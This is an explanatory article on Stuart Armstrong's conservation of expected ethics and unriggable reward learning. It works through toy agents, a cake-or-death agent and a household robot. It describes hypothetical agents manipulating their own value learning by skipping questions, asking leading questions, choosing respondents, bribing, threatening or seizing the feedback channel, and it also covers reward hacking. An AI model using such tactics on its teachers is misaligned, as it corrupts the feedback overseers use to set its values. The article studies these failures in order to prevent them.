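# Conservation of expected ethics and unriggable reward learning

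## Agents that learn their values, and the rule of expected evidence

Conservation of expected ethics is a condition on artificial agents that learn what to value while they are already acting. It requires that none of the agent's actions should change, on average, the values it expects to end up with. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed it in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (2015). He modelled it on a theorem about ordinary beliefs, which says that a reasoner who obeys the rules of probability cannot expect new evidence, on average, to raise or lower its confidence in a claim. In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) formally defined a similar condition and called it unriggability. They wrote about reward functions instead of the values and utility functions of the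 2015 paper, because "reward function" is the term used in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can.

### Why designers have agents learn a reward function

A reward function defines an agent's task by scoring what the agent does. Games often come with a scoring rule, such as plus for a win and minus for a loss, but elsewhere somebody has to write one. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a simulated robot learning to walk, where the designers add up a term for survival, a term for forward movement and a penalty for control effort. Each term is a guess at part of what good walking is. If the guess is poor, the agent may score well by doing something nobody wanted, which is called reward hacking. Armstrong and colleagues describe how designers tend to start with a simple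 proxy, watch the agent find an unintended behaviour that the proxy rewards, add a requirement, and try again.

For many tasks, even the first proxy is hard to write. Nobody has a formula for a good answer to an arbitrary question, which is why developers of language models turned to human feedback, according to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare two outputs and say which is better, a second model, called the reward model, learns to predict these judgements, and training then pushes the language model towards outputs that the reward model scores highly. An agent can also infer a reward function from an expert's demonstrations or from a description of the state it should bring about.

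The evidence seldom shows which reward function is correct. Yu and colleagues note that several reward functions may explain the same expert's behaviour equally well, so it is natural for a learning agent to assign probabilities to several candidates and update them as it receives more evidence.

### Learning first, and learning while acting

The simplest form of reward learning has two stages. First, the designers gather demonstrations or comparisons, fit a reward function to them and freeze it. Then the agent starts to optimise that function. The function may contain mistakes, but the agent's actions cannot change it because it was frozen before the agent began to act.

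Armstrong and colleagues study the other arrangement, which they call "one life" learning, in which the agent learns its reward function while pursuing it. One advantage is that a person can correct the reward function when the agent discovers an exploit, which a frozen function does not allow. David Silver and Richard Sutton made a proposal of this sort in 2025, which the essay *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* quotes at length. In one of their examples, the user asks for help learning Spanish and the reward function returns the user's exam results. The user also reports how satisfied they are during the learning, and the reward function adapts.

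Current practice lies somewhere between the two. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) describes an iterative form of RLHF in which each round trains a reward model on human comparisons, updates the language model to score well on it, and has the updated model produce new pairs of answers for people to compare. The model's behaviour in one round therefore supplies the evidence for the next round's reward function. But each update optimises for the current reward model, and its objective does not reward answers for shifting the next one. The agents in the 2015 and 2020 papers, by contrast, choose actions partly by which reward function they will end up with, so human feedback becomes one more thing for them to optimise.

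### Motivated value selection

Learning values differs from learning facts in an important way, because the agent already has values when it learns new ones. Armstrong observes that an agent with no values would have no motivation to do anything, including learn. But most values give an agent a reason to keep them, since an agent that changes its goals will stop pursuing the old ones.

A capable agent also has a model of the world that includes its teachers. Before asking its programmer, "Should I do action A?", it can estimate how likely a "yes" is. If its current values favour A and it expects a "no", it may serve those values better by not asking, or by wording the question to get a different answer. Armstrong calls this motivated value selection. The agent manipulates the process that selects its values, so its current values partly determine its future ones.

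Armstrong lists several ways an agent could do this. It could choose whom to ask about what, wait until a respondent was tired or particularly alert, use ambiguous wording or leading questions, or pick its hypothetical cases with care. He illustrates the last method with the trolley problem. People tend to react differently to pulling a lever that diverts a train onto one person and to pushing someone into its path, although the two cases are formally much alike. An agent that has to generalise from simple examples could therefore present whichever version yields the example it wants. Cruder methods include bribes, threats and taking over the communication channel. In an earlier post, *Proper value learning through indifference*, Armstrong described a subtler possibility, that the agent might only choose the order in which it processes its evidence. Programmers would find that hard to detect,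 since a clever agent may predict its own updating better than they can.

Armstrong offers this as a forecast about sufficiently advanced agents and reports no experiment. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) describes a related problem. It models people whose preferences change, partly because of the AI systems they deal with, and finds that techniques which treat preferences as fixed can implicitly reward a system for influencing them. In that model people's preferences actually change, whereas in most of Armstrong's cases the agent only needs to get a different answer from the person and treat it as the truth about what to value.

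### The vocabulary, with one example

Armstrong and colleagues illustrate their terms with a child who asks a parent for career advice. The child asks either the mother or the father one question and accepts the answer, "banker" or "doctor", as final. Bankers get rewards more easily than doctors do.

| Term | Meaning | For the child |
|---|---|---|
| Policy (π) | The agent's rule for choosing its next action, given everything it has done and seen | Ask the mother, ask the father, or toss a coin to decide |
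| History (h) | The sequence of actions and observations so far; a complete history runs to the end of the interaction | Four complete histories, such as "asked the mother, heard 'banker'" |
| Environment (μ) | One way the world may respond to actions | Four environments, one for each pair of answers the parents might have ready |
| Prior (ξ) | The agent's initial probability for each environment | For instance, one quarter for each of the four |
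| Reward function (R) | A rule that gives every complete history a number, which the agent tries to make large | The banker function gives 10 to every history, the doctor function gives 1 |
| Reward-learning process (ρ) | A rule that turns each complete history into probabilities over reward functions | The career that the parent names gets probability 1 |

The child's beliefs about the environment are separate from its beliefs about its reward function, so it can be certain about one and uncertain about the other. Suppose each of the four environments has prior probability one quarter, and the child hears "banker" from the mother. This rules out two environments and leaves the other two with probability one half each, because the father might still have said either career. The child is still uncertain about its parents but has no doubt about its career, since the reward-learning process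 depends only on the answer it received.

That process need not be learning in the ordinary sense. Suppose the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", so neither answer can tell it anything new. The rule in the last row of the table still applies, and the child in effect chooses its own career by choosing which parent to ask. If it wants the larger reward, it will ask the mother and collect 10 instead of 1. Suppose instead that the child is sure its parents agree but doesn't know on which career. Both parents would then give the same answer, so the child can't push the answer towards banking by choosing whom to ask.

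### Conservation of expected evidence

With a belief about a settled fact, an agent that reasons correctly is always in the position of this last child, whatever it chooses to look at. The proof takes three lines. Let $q$ be any claim, and suppose that the agent is about to make an observation that will come out either as $o$ or as its negation, $\neg o$. Write $P$ for the agent's present probabilities and $P_{\text{new}}$ for those it will have afterwards. Then

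$$
\begin{aligned}
E\big[P_{\text{new}}(q)\big] &= P(q \mid o)\,P(o) + P(q \mid \neg o)\,P(\neg o)\\
&= P(q \wedge o) + P(q \wedge \neg o)\\
&= P(q).
\end{aligned}
$$

The first line averages the agent's two possible new probabilities for $q$, each weighted by the probability that the agent will come to hold it. Because the agent is Bayesian, its new probability for $q$ after seeing $o$ is its current $P(q \mid o)$. The second line follows from the definition of conditional probability, by which $P(q \mid o)$ times $P(o)$ is the probability that $q$ and $o$ are both true. The third line follows because exactly one of $o$ and $\neg o$ will happen, so the two terms cover every way $q$ can be true and add up to $P(q)$. An observation with more possible results only adds terms to the sum.

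A case with numbers shows how much room this leaves for learning. Before asking anything, the child gives probability 0.5 to the claim that the mother favours medicine. It could first look at her desk for a medical journal. If she favours medicine there is a 36 per cent chance that one lies there, and if she does not, a 4 per cent chance. The child therefore expects to find a journal with probability 0.5 × 0.36 + 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.20. Finding one would raise its confidence to 0.18 / 0.20 = 0.9. Finding none would lower it to 0.32 / 0.80 = 0.4. The average of the two is

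$$0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.8 \times 0.4 = 0.18 + 0.32 = 0.5,$$

which is where the child began. Its confidence is certain to move, and will probably fall, but the likely small fall exactly offsets the unlikely large rise: 0.8 times a drop of 0.1 equals 0.2 times a gain of 0.4.

Choosing a different test doesn't change the child's expected probability either. If it stays away from the desk, its probability remains at 0.5. If it asks the mother and she answers truthfully, the probability moves to 1 or 0 with equal chances, so the average is still 0.5. The choice of test affects how widely the possible results spread, but not their mean. The same holds at every step in a series of observations, which makes the probability a martingale, a quantity whose average next value, given everything the agent knows so far, equals its present value. This reasoning assumes that looking at the desk doesn't change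 the mother's opinion, and it may not apply to actions that change the fact the child is trying to learn.

### Where the rule comes from

The mathematics is old. The reference page *Conservation of Expected Evidence* on LessWrong, a discussion forum on reasoning and AI, lists the law of total expectation and the law of iterated expectations as other names for the rule. Armstrong's name for it comes from a post of the same title by Eliezer Yudkowsky on that forum. Armstrong did not think the result was very advanced, but he knew of no earlier text that had put it in those terms.

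In 1984 the philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed a closely related rule, the reflection principle, which says, roughly, that someone who knows what their future probabilities will be should hold those probabilities now. Armstrong treats conservation of expected evidence as the probabilistic version of this principle. *Belief and the Problem of Ulysses and the Sirens* (van Fraassen, 1995) gives a more general version, which requires only that a person's present opinion lie within the range of opinions they think they may come to hold. This is weaker than requiring the present probability to equal the expected future one. In the desk example, where the later probability will be 0.4 or 0.9, the general principle allows any present value between the two, while conservation of expected evidence requires 0.5.

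Van Fraassen supports the principle by describing a weather forecaster who announces a 50 per cent chance of rain on the evening news. By the forecaster's own procedures, every possible set of overnight data will bring the figure below 20 per cent by morning. Anyone who noticed this would call the evening forecast defective without having to wait to see whether it rained.

Critics answered with cases like that of Ulysses, who foresees that the sirens' song will derange his judgement but has no reason to adopt the deranged opinions in advance. Spohn (2023), in *A Generalization of the Reflection Principle*, therefore describes the 1984 principle as one about learning, or about favourable changes of opinion in general. This restriction matters for agents that can tamper with their teachers, because an answer obtained by threats no more counts as learning than an opinion induced by a song.

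Van Fraassen's argument also applies to values. He imagines a boy, Pierino, who today values one block as highly as three marbles and knows that in a year he will value one marble as highly as three blocks. Pierino will happily trade three marbles for one block now, and in a year he will happily give nine blocks to get the three marbles back. He ends with the marbles he started with and eight fewer blocks, though each trade seemed fair to him when he made it. Van Fraassen had come to doubt that arguments from sure losses were a good foundation for a theory of opinion, and kept them only as a guide to thought. But he drew the lesson that Pierino's present valuation should lie within the range of those he may later have. Armstrong's 2015 condition places a similar requirement on a machine, with the average in place of the range.

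## The 2015 condition on expected values

Van Fraassen's Pierino has one set of values today and another next year. The agent in Armstrong's 2015 paper instead holds several candidate values at once and gives each a probability of being correct. Learning about values changes those probabilities, so Armstrong could write his requirement as an equation about them.

### The decision rule

The candidates are utility functions, which score possible worlds much as reward functions score histories. Armstrong writes $C(u)$ for the claim that the utility function $u$ is the correct one. He doesn't assume that there is a true morality for the agent to discover. A utility function is "correct" if it passes whatever test the designers have programmed into the agent, such as a programmer's endorsement. The agent picks its action by this rule:

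$$
\underset{a\in A}{\arg\max}\ \sum_{w\in W} P(w\mid e,a)\left(\sum_{u\in U} u(w)\,P(C(u)\mid w)\right) \tag{1}
$$

In this formula, $u(w)$ is the score that $u$ gives to the world $w$, and $P(C(u)\mid w)$ is the probability that $u$ is correct if $w$ is the actual world. For each world these probabilities add up to 1, so the inner sum is the world's average score across all the candidates in $U$. The term $P(w\mid e,a)$ is the probability of $w$ given the evidence $e$ that the agent has seen and the action $a$ that it is considering. The outer sum averages over the worlds in $W$, and "arg max" picks the action in $A$ with the largest result.

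The designers decide how the agent learns values when they choose $P(C(u)\mid w)$. In an earlier forum post, *Cake, or death!*, Armstrong described an agent that is 99 per cent sure that "murder is bad" is the correct morality, given a world where every programmer it asks says so. The probability need not be 0 or 1 in any world, so the agent may remain unsure of its values even after collecting all the evidence.

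A world in this sense covers everything that actually happens, including what the agent does and hears, so it is closer to a complete history than to an environment. Armstrong's running example, taken from an Eddie Izzard comedy sketch, depends on this definition. An agent can bake one cake or cause three deaths. It assigns probability 0.5 to each of two utility functions, one that counts cakes and one that counts deaths. Before acting, it can ask its programmer which is correct, and the answer will settle the question. There are three worlds: the agent asks and hears "cake", it asks and hears "death", or it doesn't ask.

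Suppose the agent thinks the programmer is equally likely to say "cake" or "death". If it asks and hears "cake", it bakes one cake and scores 1. If it hears "death", it causes three deaths and scores 3. Its expected score from asking is therefore 2. If it doesn't ask, it values one cake at 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 and three deaths at 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, so it causes the deaths and expects a score of 1.5. The agent will therefore ask, for the ordinary reason that knowing the answer leads to a better decision.

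### Conserving the average

Suppose the agent has worked out from earlier evidence that the programmer would say "cake". Asking will lead to one cake and a score of 1. If the agent doesn't ask, it stays evenly split between the two utility functions and still expects 1.5 from causing three deaths. So it causes the deaths without asking, because its values change only when it actually receives an answer, even if it already knows what the answer would be.

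If the agent could make three cakes or one death, it would have the opposite incentive. Asking would then be worth 3 and not asking 1.5, so the agent would give up anything worth less than 1.5 to get the question answered. Armstrong warns that this sacrifice might include very painful effects on people.

To remove both incentives, he required that

$$
\forall u\ \ \forall a\in A:\quad E\big(P(C(u)\mid a)\big)=P(C(u)). \tag{2}
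$$

The left side is the agent's current expectation of the probability it will give $u$ after action $a$. The right side is the probability it gives $u$ now. Conservation of expected ethics requires the two to be equal for every utility function and every action, including doing nothing. In *Cake, or death!* Armstrong had called the same equation "conservation of expected correctness" and explained it as the requirement that the prior probability $P(C(u))$ be well defined whatever the agent does.

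As with ordinary evidence, the equation still allows learning. When the agent can't predict the answer, asking moves its probability for cake from 0.5 to 0 or 1 with equal chances. But the equation forbids a move from 0.5 that is certain to end at 1. An agent that satisfies the equation and foresees the answer "cake" must already give cake a probability of 1, whether or not it asks. It will then bake one cake and score 1 in either case, so it gains nothing by not asking.

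One reader of *Cake, or death!* suggested redefining a "world" to specify how the programmer would respond to each thing the agent might do. The programmer's readiness to say "cake" would then already be part of the world in which the agent doesn't ask, and the problem would seem to go away. Armstrong's equation keeps the original definition and restricts the probabilities instead. Designers have to impose that restriction, because equation 1 doesn't guarantee it, even for an agent that predicts the programmer perfectly.

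### "The moral value is the hard one"

Equation 2 deals with statements purely about values, such as "cake is moral". Armstrong found that it fails for statements that mix values with facts.

In his counterexample the agent can make either three of the thing he calls "easy" or one of the thing he calls "hard". It doesn't yet know which thing is easy, but it will find out before it has to choose. It still gives each utility function a probability of 0.5. If it learns nothing more, it will make three of the easy thing and expect a utility of 0.5 × 3 = 1.5.

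Suppose, however, that the agent can ask a reliable source about its values, and that it expects to hear "the moral value is the hard one". After hearing this and finding out which option is hard, it will know which option is moral, but it can make only one of it. Its expected utility from asking is 1, compared with 1.5 from not asking, so it prefers not to ask. If it expected to hear that the moral value was the easy one, asking would raise its expected utility from 1.5 to 3, and it would strongly prefer to ask.

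Equation 2 does not rule this out, because the statement is symmetric between cake and death. The figures below assume that each option is equally likely to be the easy one.

| | If the agent doesn't ask | If it asks and hears "the moral value is the hard one" |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that cake is correct | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| The same, given that cake is easy | 0.5 | 0 |
| The same, given that cake is hard | 0.5 | 1 |
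| Expected utility | 1.5 | 1 |

The overall probability stays at 0.5, as equation 2 requires. But the agent knows that asking will lower its probability for cake if cake is easy and raise it if cake is hard. In both cases, its values move away from whatever it can make in the greatest quantity.

The agent avoids the question only when it can predict the answer and can keep that answer from counting by not hearing it. If it thought "hard" and "easy" were equally likely answers, asking would give it 1 or 3 with equal probability, an average of 2, so it would ask even though it might get bad news.

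### Conserving the conditional probabilities

Armstrong's stronger condition applies the same requirement to probabilities that are conditional on a fact. For any fact $h$,

$$
\forall u\ \ \forall a\in A:\quad E\big(P(C(u)\mid h,a)\big)=P(C(u)\mid h). \tag{3}
$$

Equation 2 is the special case where $h$ is always true and so gives the agent no information. The average on the left should weight each possible answer by its probability given $h$. Conditioning on $h$ makes no difference in the counterexample, because the agent is certain what it will hear.

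To see how equation 3 removes the incentive, let $h$ be "death is easy". If the agent asks, it will give death a probability of 0 given this fact. Equation 3 says that the probability after asking must equal the present one on average, so the present one must be 0 too. And since the equation also covers the action of not asking, the probability there must again be 0:

$$
P(C(u_d)\mid \text{death is easy, don't ask}) = P(C(u_d)\mid \text{death is easy}) = 0,
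$$

where $u_d$ is the utility function that counts deaths. The same reasoning applies if cake is easy. So the agent that keeps quiet will still learn which option is easy, conclude that the other is moral, and make one of that. Its expected utility is 1 whether it asks or not.

Armstrong thought equations 1 and 3 together seemed enough to rule out motivated value selection, though he gave no general proof. An agent that obeyed both would judge its future actions by its future values and have no reason to avoid learning about values, facts or mixtures of the two, as long as the learning took no time or resources. It would seek information about its values only to make better decisions. If it could not affect the world, it would be indifferent to changes in its values.

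*Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) connects a similar condition to the benefits of learning. In its model, an agent may examine an option more closely and find that it divides into versions with different values. The agent's present valuation must equal the valuation it expects to have after this refinement. If it also thinks the versions may differ in value, it has a positive probability of discovering and choosing a better option. The cake agent that couldn't predict its programmer gained in a similar way, because asking raised its expected utility from 1.5 to 2.

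Designers may want more than this, at least early on, when an agent knows little about its values and should be eager to learn them. Armstrong allowed for adding such a preference, but doing so would upset the balance. An agent that preferred to be settled in its values might avoid someone it expected to contradict its earlier teachers, because the conversation would make it unlearn something. He thought that starting from equations 1 and 3 would at least let designers estimate the effect of the added preference precisely.

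### Doubts about building such an agent

Armstrong didn't know how to build an agent that satisfied equation 3. One idea was to start with rough probabilities for the utility functions and for factual statements, then normalise them until the required equalities held. He couldn't tell whether this would work in general or whether a few extreme values might distort the result. He spent the rest of the paper on a different design, which makes an agent indifferent to changes in its values without assigning probabilities to whether they are correct.

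*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) studies agents that tamper with their own reward signal. It applies a closely related condition to single actions. An action is "expected ethics preserving" if the agent's expected probability for each utility function after the action equals its probability before the action. The paper's agent can still learn about its true utility function.

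However, simply banning all other actions would give the wrong result for the agent that foresees the answer "cake". Asking would move the probability it gives to "cake" from 0.5 to 1, so the ban would forbid asking, and the agent would cause three deaths. Armstrong wanted the agent to value cake already, which requires changing its probabilities.

He also worried that equation 3 might be too strong to be useful, and that designers might have to restrict the facts $h$ to which it applies. He gave no example, but the agent that really doesn't know whether its programmer will say "cake" or "death" provides one, where $h$ is "the agent bakes a cake". If the agent asks, it will bake a cake only after hearing that cake is correct, so the probability that cake is correct, given $h$, is 1. If it tosses a coin to decide what to make, the cake is no evidence about values, and the probability is 0.5.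 Equation 3 requires both probabilities to equal $P(C(u)\mid h)$, which is impossible because they differ, even though the agent has manipulated nobody.

This agent fails because this $h$ depends on the agent's own actions. It would pass if $h$ could only be a fact that its actions don't affect, such as which option is easy. In 2020, Armstrong and colleagues based uninfluenceability on learning about such facts, while they defined unriggability by comparing averages of reward functions rather than averages of probabilities.

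### Weak Desire Reflection

Armstrong believed that equation 3 was new. Philosophers already had a principle close to equation 2. In a comment on Armstrong's *Conservation of Expected Ethics isn't enough* (2016), the AI safety researcher Ryan Carey wrote that conservation of expected ethics was roughly what the philosopher Frank Arntzenius had called Weak Desire Reflection.

*No Regrets* (Arntzenius, 2007) starts from the maxim that a rational person should not be able to foresee regretting their decisions. Under its principle of Desire Reflection, how desirable something is to a person now must equal how desirable they expect it to be later, on average. This allows someone to prefer bananas today while knowing that they will prefer oranges tomorrow, but it rules out wanting a banana for tomorrow's lunch while knowing that by tomorrow morning they will want an orange for that lunch.

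Like van Fraassen, Arntzenius supported his principle with a story about foreseeable losses. Suppose a merchant will give you orange juice in two days. Today you would pay 10 cents to change that order to coffee, but you know that tomorrow you will pay 10 cents to change it back. The merchant can collect 20 cents and still give you the juice. Arntzenius conceded that you might see this coming and refuse the first trade, but he still found foreseeable reversals deeply worrying. He compared them to preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, which seems irrational even if you are shrewd enough to avoid losing money by it.

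For his own purposes he needed only the weak form, which says that merely updating on evidence should never cause a violation. Joyce (2009), in *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*, wrote this as

$$
U_0(A)=\sum_x P_0\big(U_1(A)=x\big)\,x ,
$$

where $U_0(A)$ is the utility that an agent now gives to an act $A$, and $U_1(A)$ is the utility that it will give to $A$ after taking in new evidence. Arntzenius's argument for the principle involves a friend who starts with your beliefs and your utilities and then learns something more. The friend may not pass on the information but may advise you what to do. Surely, he argued, you should follow the advice. A future self who differs from you only in having more information is in the same position as the friend, so your present desires should match, on average, the ones you expect that self to have.

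This argument applies to Armstrong's agent only if its later self is better informed. When the agent can't predict its programmer, it learns from the answer which utility function is correct, so it has the same reason to defer to its later self as you have to follow your friend. But an agent that already foresees the answer "cake" learns nothing from hearing it. Its later self has different values but no new information, so the friend argument gives the earlier self no reason to defer. Equation 2 rules this out by requiring the agent to adopt the foreseen values at once.

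Another difference is that Desire Reflection averages the desirability of an option, while equation 2 averages the probability that a utility function is correct. In the "hard one" case, the agent values the plan "make three of whatever is easy" at 1.5 before asking, and knows it will value the same plan at 0 after asking. Equation 2 allows this change but the full form of Desire Reflection forbids it, so Carey is right to say "roughly".

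Arntzenius used the weak principle to criticise evidential decision theory, which ranks acts by the results someone would expect on learning that they had performed them. His example is a version of Newcomb's problem. Mary can take box A alone or take both A and B. Box B holds \$1. Box A holds \$10 if a predictor who is right 90 per cent of the time predicted that she would take A alone, and otherwise nothing. Evidential decision theory values taking A alone at 0.9 × \$10 = \$9 and taking both at 0.9 × \$1 + 0.1 × \$11 = \$2. Mary types in her choice and then sees what is in the boxes, by which time she is no longer sure what she typed. If A is empty, she will value both boxes at \$1 and A alone at \$0. If A holds \$10, she will value both at \$11 and A alone at \$10. So she prefers A alone now, but knows that she will prefer both whatever she sees in the boxes.

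This happens because updating conserves the average of unconditional probabilities, but not always of conditional ones. Given that she takes A alone, Mary's probability that it holds \$10 is 0.9. Looking inside will move this to 1 or 0. If she thinks she is equally likely to make either choice, her overall probability of finding the \$10 is 0.5, so the average is also 0.5 rather than 0.9. Weighting the two outcomes by their probabilities given that she takes A alone brings the average back to 0.9. For the same reason, the average in equation 3 must be conditional on $h$.

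Causal decision theory ranks acts by what they bring about. It weights the possible contents of the boxes by Mary's plain probabilities, which updating does conserve. Arntzenius showed that the theory satisfies the weak principle in her case, and he extended the result to chancy worlds, but only for information that an agent could get before acting.

Wolfgang Schwarz, in *Desire Reflection*, showed why that restriction is needed. Mary can buy a \$1 lottery ticket that has an even chance of winning \$1,000. If she doesn't buy one, an administrative error still gives her a 0.0001 chance of the prize. She should obviously buy. Later, having forgotten whether she bought one, she learns whether she won. If she won, she will hope she didn't buy a ticket, since \$1,000 is better than \$999. If she lost, she will hope the same, since \$0 is better than losing \$1. She can foresee both reactions,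 and buying is still rational. Schwarz concluded that the averaging form of Desire Reflection is false as a general principle. In *Preference Reflection (EDC, ch.7, part 2)*, he still found it plausible that if someone would judge A the better choice whatever the answer to a question, they should choose A without knowing the answer.

The contents of Newcomb's boxes are settled before Mary chooses, but buying a lottery ticket changes her chance of winning. In the lottery, her present desires can therefore differ from her expected future desires without any irrationality, just as the honest cake agent failed equation 3 when $h$ was a fact about its own baking.

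## Why Bayesian updating is not enough

Armstrong's early posts described agents that avoided questions because they could foresee how the answers would change their values. He said that these agents violated a conservation law. This puzzled some readers, because the agents seemed to be Bayesian, and every Bayesian conserves expected evidence.

Armstrong answered that the agents were Bayesian and that he was asking them for something more. Any Bayesian agent following a fixed policy can't expect its probability for a claim to rise or fall, on average, as it carries out that policy. This is easy to confuse with a different property, that the average is the same whichever policy the agent chooses. The second property holds when the claim concerns something the agent can't affect, but it may not hold otherwise.

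### The coin on the rock

Armstrong uses a coin example to separate the two claims in *Learning and manipulating learning*, a 2020 post that introduces the paper from the same year. Someone flips a coin and leaves it on a rock. An hour from now, you may visit it for a few minutes. Armstrong asks for the probability that the coin will show heads two hours from now.

The natural answer is one half for now, to be updated after the visit. The coin will later show whichever side you last see. This looks like ordinary learning, with a prior and a rule for updating it. Armstrong then adds that you may turn the coin over during your visit. The update rule still works perfectly, because the coin will go on showing whichever side you leave facing up.

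Let $H$ be the claim that the coin will show heads in two hours, and let $o_H$ and $o_T$ be the two possible last observations. Conservation of expected evidence requires

$$
P(H)=P(H\mid o_H)\,P(o_H)+P(H\mid o_T)\,P(o_T)=1\times P(o_H)+0\times P(o_T)=P(o_H).
$$

The equation holds if you only intend to look, since $P(o_H)$ is then one half. But if you intend to leave the coin heads up, $P(o_H)$ is 1, which doesn't match the prior of one half. Armstrong attributes the mismatch to $o_H$ having no well-defined probability for an agent that might turn the coin over. He notes that the same is true in all traditional decision theory, where an agent's observations depend on an action it has yet to choose.

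The probabilities become well defined once the agent has a plan:

| Plan | Probability of heads before the visit | Probability of heads after the visit | Average after the visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look, and leave the coin alone | 0.5 | 1 or 0, equally likely | 0.5 |
| Stay away | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Leave the coin heads up | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Leave the coin tails up | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In every row, the average after the visit equals the probability before it. Bayesian reasoning guarantees this. For any claim $X$ and any policy $\pi$,

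$$
\sum_{h} P(h\mid\pi)\,P(X\mid h,\pi)=P(X\mid\pi), \tag{4}
$$

where the sum covers every history $h$ that the agent might have seen by some later time. The proof is the same as for a single observation, with each probability now conditional on $\pi$.

But the rows don't all have the same average. For that, the agent would also need

$$
P(X\mid\pi)=P(X\mid\pi')\quad\text{for all policies }\pi\text{ and }\pi', \tag{5}
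$$

and nothing in the rules of probability guarantees this. Conservation of expected ethics requires both equalities, with $X$ as the claim that some utility function is correct. Equation 2 set the expected probability after every action equal to a single present probability, and no such number exists unless the policies agree on it. Armstrong had made the comparison between actions explicit in 2014, when he rewrote the condition to say that the expected probability must be the same after any two actions. He thought that his original wording gave too much weight to the default of doing nothing.

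An agent might try to assign heads a single current probability by treating its own choice as uncertain. If it thinks it is equally likely to leave the coin heads up or tails up, its probability for heads is 0.5, and choosing will move this to 1 or 0. The average of the two is still 0.5, but the agent decides which way the probability moves. If the coin determines its reward function, and the function for tails is easier to satisfy, the agent will leave the coin tails up every time, and its earlier 0.5 will have been a bad forecast of its own behaviour.

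### The definition of 2018

Armstrong built both equalities into a definition in his two-part post *Reward function learning* (2018). His example is a household robot that can specialise in cooking or washing but doesn't yet know which it should do. There is a lever in a room at each end of the house. Entering the left-hand room sets the robot's reward function to washing, and entering the right-hand room sets it to cooking. Until the robot enters one of them, it gives each reward function a probability of one half.

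Suppose the robot plans to go right. It now gives cooking a probability of 0.5 but is certain to give it 1 later, which violates equation 4. This happens because its probabilities for the reward functions come from a learning process that its designers wrote, and that process responds only to the rooms the robot has visited. The robot hasn't made any mistake about the world, and it may predict its own movements perfectly.

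The designers could make those probabilities coherent. Armstrong suggests that a robot whose policy is to go right should arguably, "on Bayesian grounds", treat cooking as correct already. His 2018 formalism therefore lets the learning process depend on the policy as well as the history. A robot that is going to the right-hand room would give cooking a probability of 1 from the start, and one going to the left-hand room would give it 0. Equation 4 would then hold for each policy, but equation 5 would fail.

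This change would not affect what the robot does. Armstrong's formula for the value of a policy uses only the probabilities of the reward functions at the end of each complete history. These are the same in both versions, so if going right was the robot's best policy before the change, it still is. The change improves the robot's Bayesian updating but does not reduce its incentive to choose its own reward function.

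The designers can't satisfy both equations while the levers work this way. Equation 4 requires the starting probability of cooking to be 1 if the robot plans to go right and 0 if it plans to go left, while equation 5 requires it to be the same under both plans. The designers therefore have to change what determines the reward function. The second part of *Reward function learning* defines a learning process as unriggable if it is "both Bayesian and independent of policy", and gives a version of the robot that meets this definition. In this version, the robot's owner replaces the lever in the right-hand room and already wants either cooking or washing. The robot thinks the two are equally likely. If it visits the owner, its probability for cooking will go to 1 or 0 with equal chances; otherwise it will stay at 0.5. The average is 0.5 under either policy, because the robot is now uncertain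 about something its movements can't change.

Another of Armstrong's posts, *Why we want unbiased learning processes*, uses his older word "unbiased" and requires only independence from policy. From any history, the probability the agent expects to give each reward function at the end must be the same under every policy. This is enough because the designers can use that shared expected value as the agent's probability at that point, and equation 4 then follows.

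### Why the child doesn't ask

Armstrong's standard example of the problem is a child who wants to steal a cookie. The child gets its morality mainly from its parents, and it strongly suspects that either parent would say stealing cookies is wrong if asked. So it avoids asking them and steals the cookie.

To show that not asking can be rational, Armstrong gives the child's outcomes numerical values. Leaving the cookie is worth 0, stealing it without having been told not to is worth 1, and stealing it after being told not to is worth −1. If the child asks, it expects to be told "no", and the best it can then do is leave the cookie and get 0. If it doesn't ask, it can steal the cookie and get 1, so it prefers not to ask. Ordinary decision theory allows these values, since an agent can care about any feature of what happens, including whether somebody has told it something.

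Suppose the child takes "stealing this cookie is wrong" to mean that a parent has told it so, and is certain that a parent would say so if asked. It should then expect the claim to become true if it plans to ask, and to stay false if it plans to keep quiet. Its beliefs are coherent under either plan, but the two plans give the claim different probabilities, so equation 5 fails.

Armstrong objects to making right and wrong depend on whether the child asks. He compares this to a rule that stealing cookies is wrong if and only if the Milky Way contains an even number of pulsars. Such a rule isn't illogical, but it isn't how we think values should work. He therefore also requires an agent to treat its expected morality as independent of its decisions. This requirement goes beyond expected utility theory, as he acknowledges, and comes from the designers' view of what it means to learn values.

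A reader of an earlier post argued that the AI should not need such an addition, because a confident prediction that its programmer will say "bad" is already evidence that the action is bad. Armstrong wants an AI to reason this way, but he said that for the child, being told is not the same as knowing that it would be told.

Other readers thought the cookie example had a simpler explanation. Parents punish a child less if they can't be sure it knew better, so a child who hasn't asked has less to fear. Many systems of authority also treat disobeying a direct order as an additional wrong, separate from the act itself. In either case, a value of −1 for stealing after a "no" seems reasonable, and the child isn't manipulating a source of moral knowledge.

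The same numbers therefore fit both a child who has found a loophole in how it learns right from wrong and a child who correctly cares whether its parents have forbidden something. Armstrong gives a medical example of the second case in *Reward functions and updating assumptions can hide a multitude of sins* (2020). An AI knows that an operation would help a patient, but it may operate only if the patient consents. Its reward should depend on what the patient says, so it has a reason to persuade the patient. The hard part is defining acceptable persuasion and genuine consent.

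Armstrong and colleagues deal with this ambiguity by judging the learning process instead of the agent's behaviour. Any reward-learning process can be rewritten as one fixed reward function, which scores each complete history by averaging the scores from the reward functions the process ends up with. An agent that maximises this function behaves exactly like the original agent, but to tell whether the original process was riggable, one also has to know what the designers meant the agent to learn.

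### Facts that the agent can change

Armstrong also uses pulsars to show which facts have the conservation property. He could study the sky and revise his estimate of how many pulsars were in the galaxy last year, but nothing he does now can make that estimate rise or fall on average. If he were powerful enough, though, he could change his expected estimate for next year by building or destroying pulsars.

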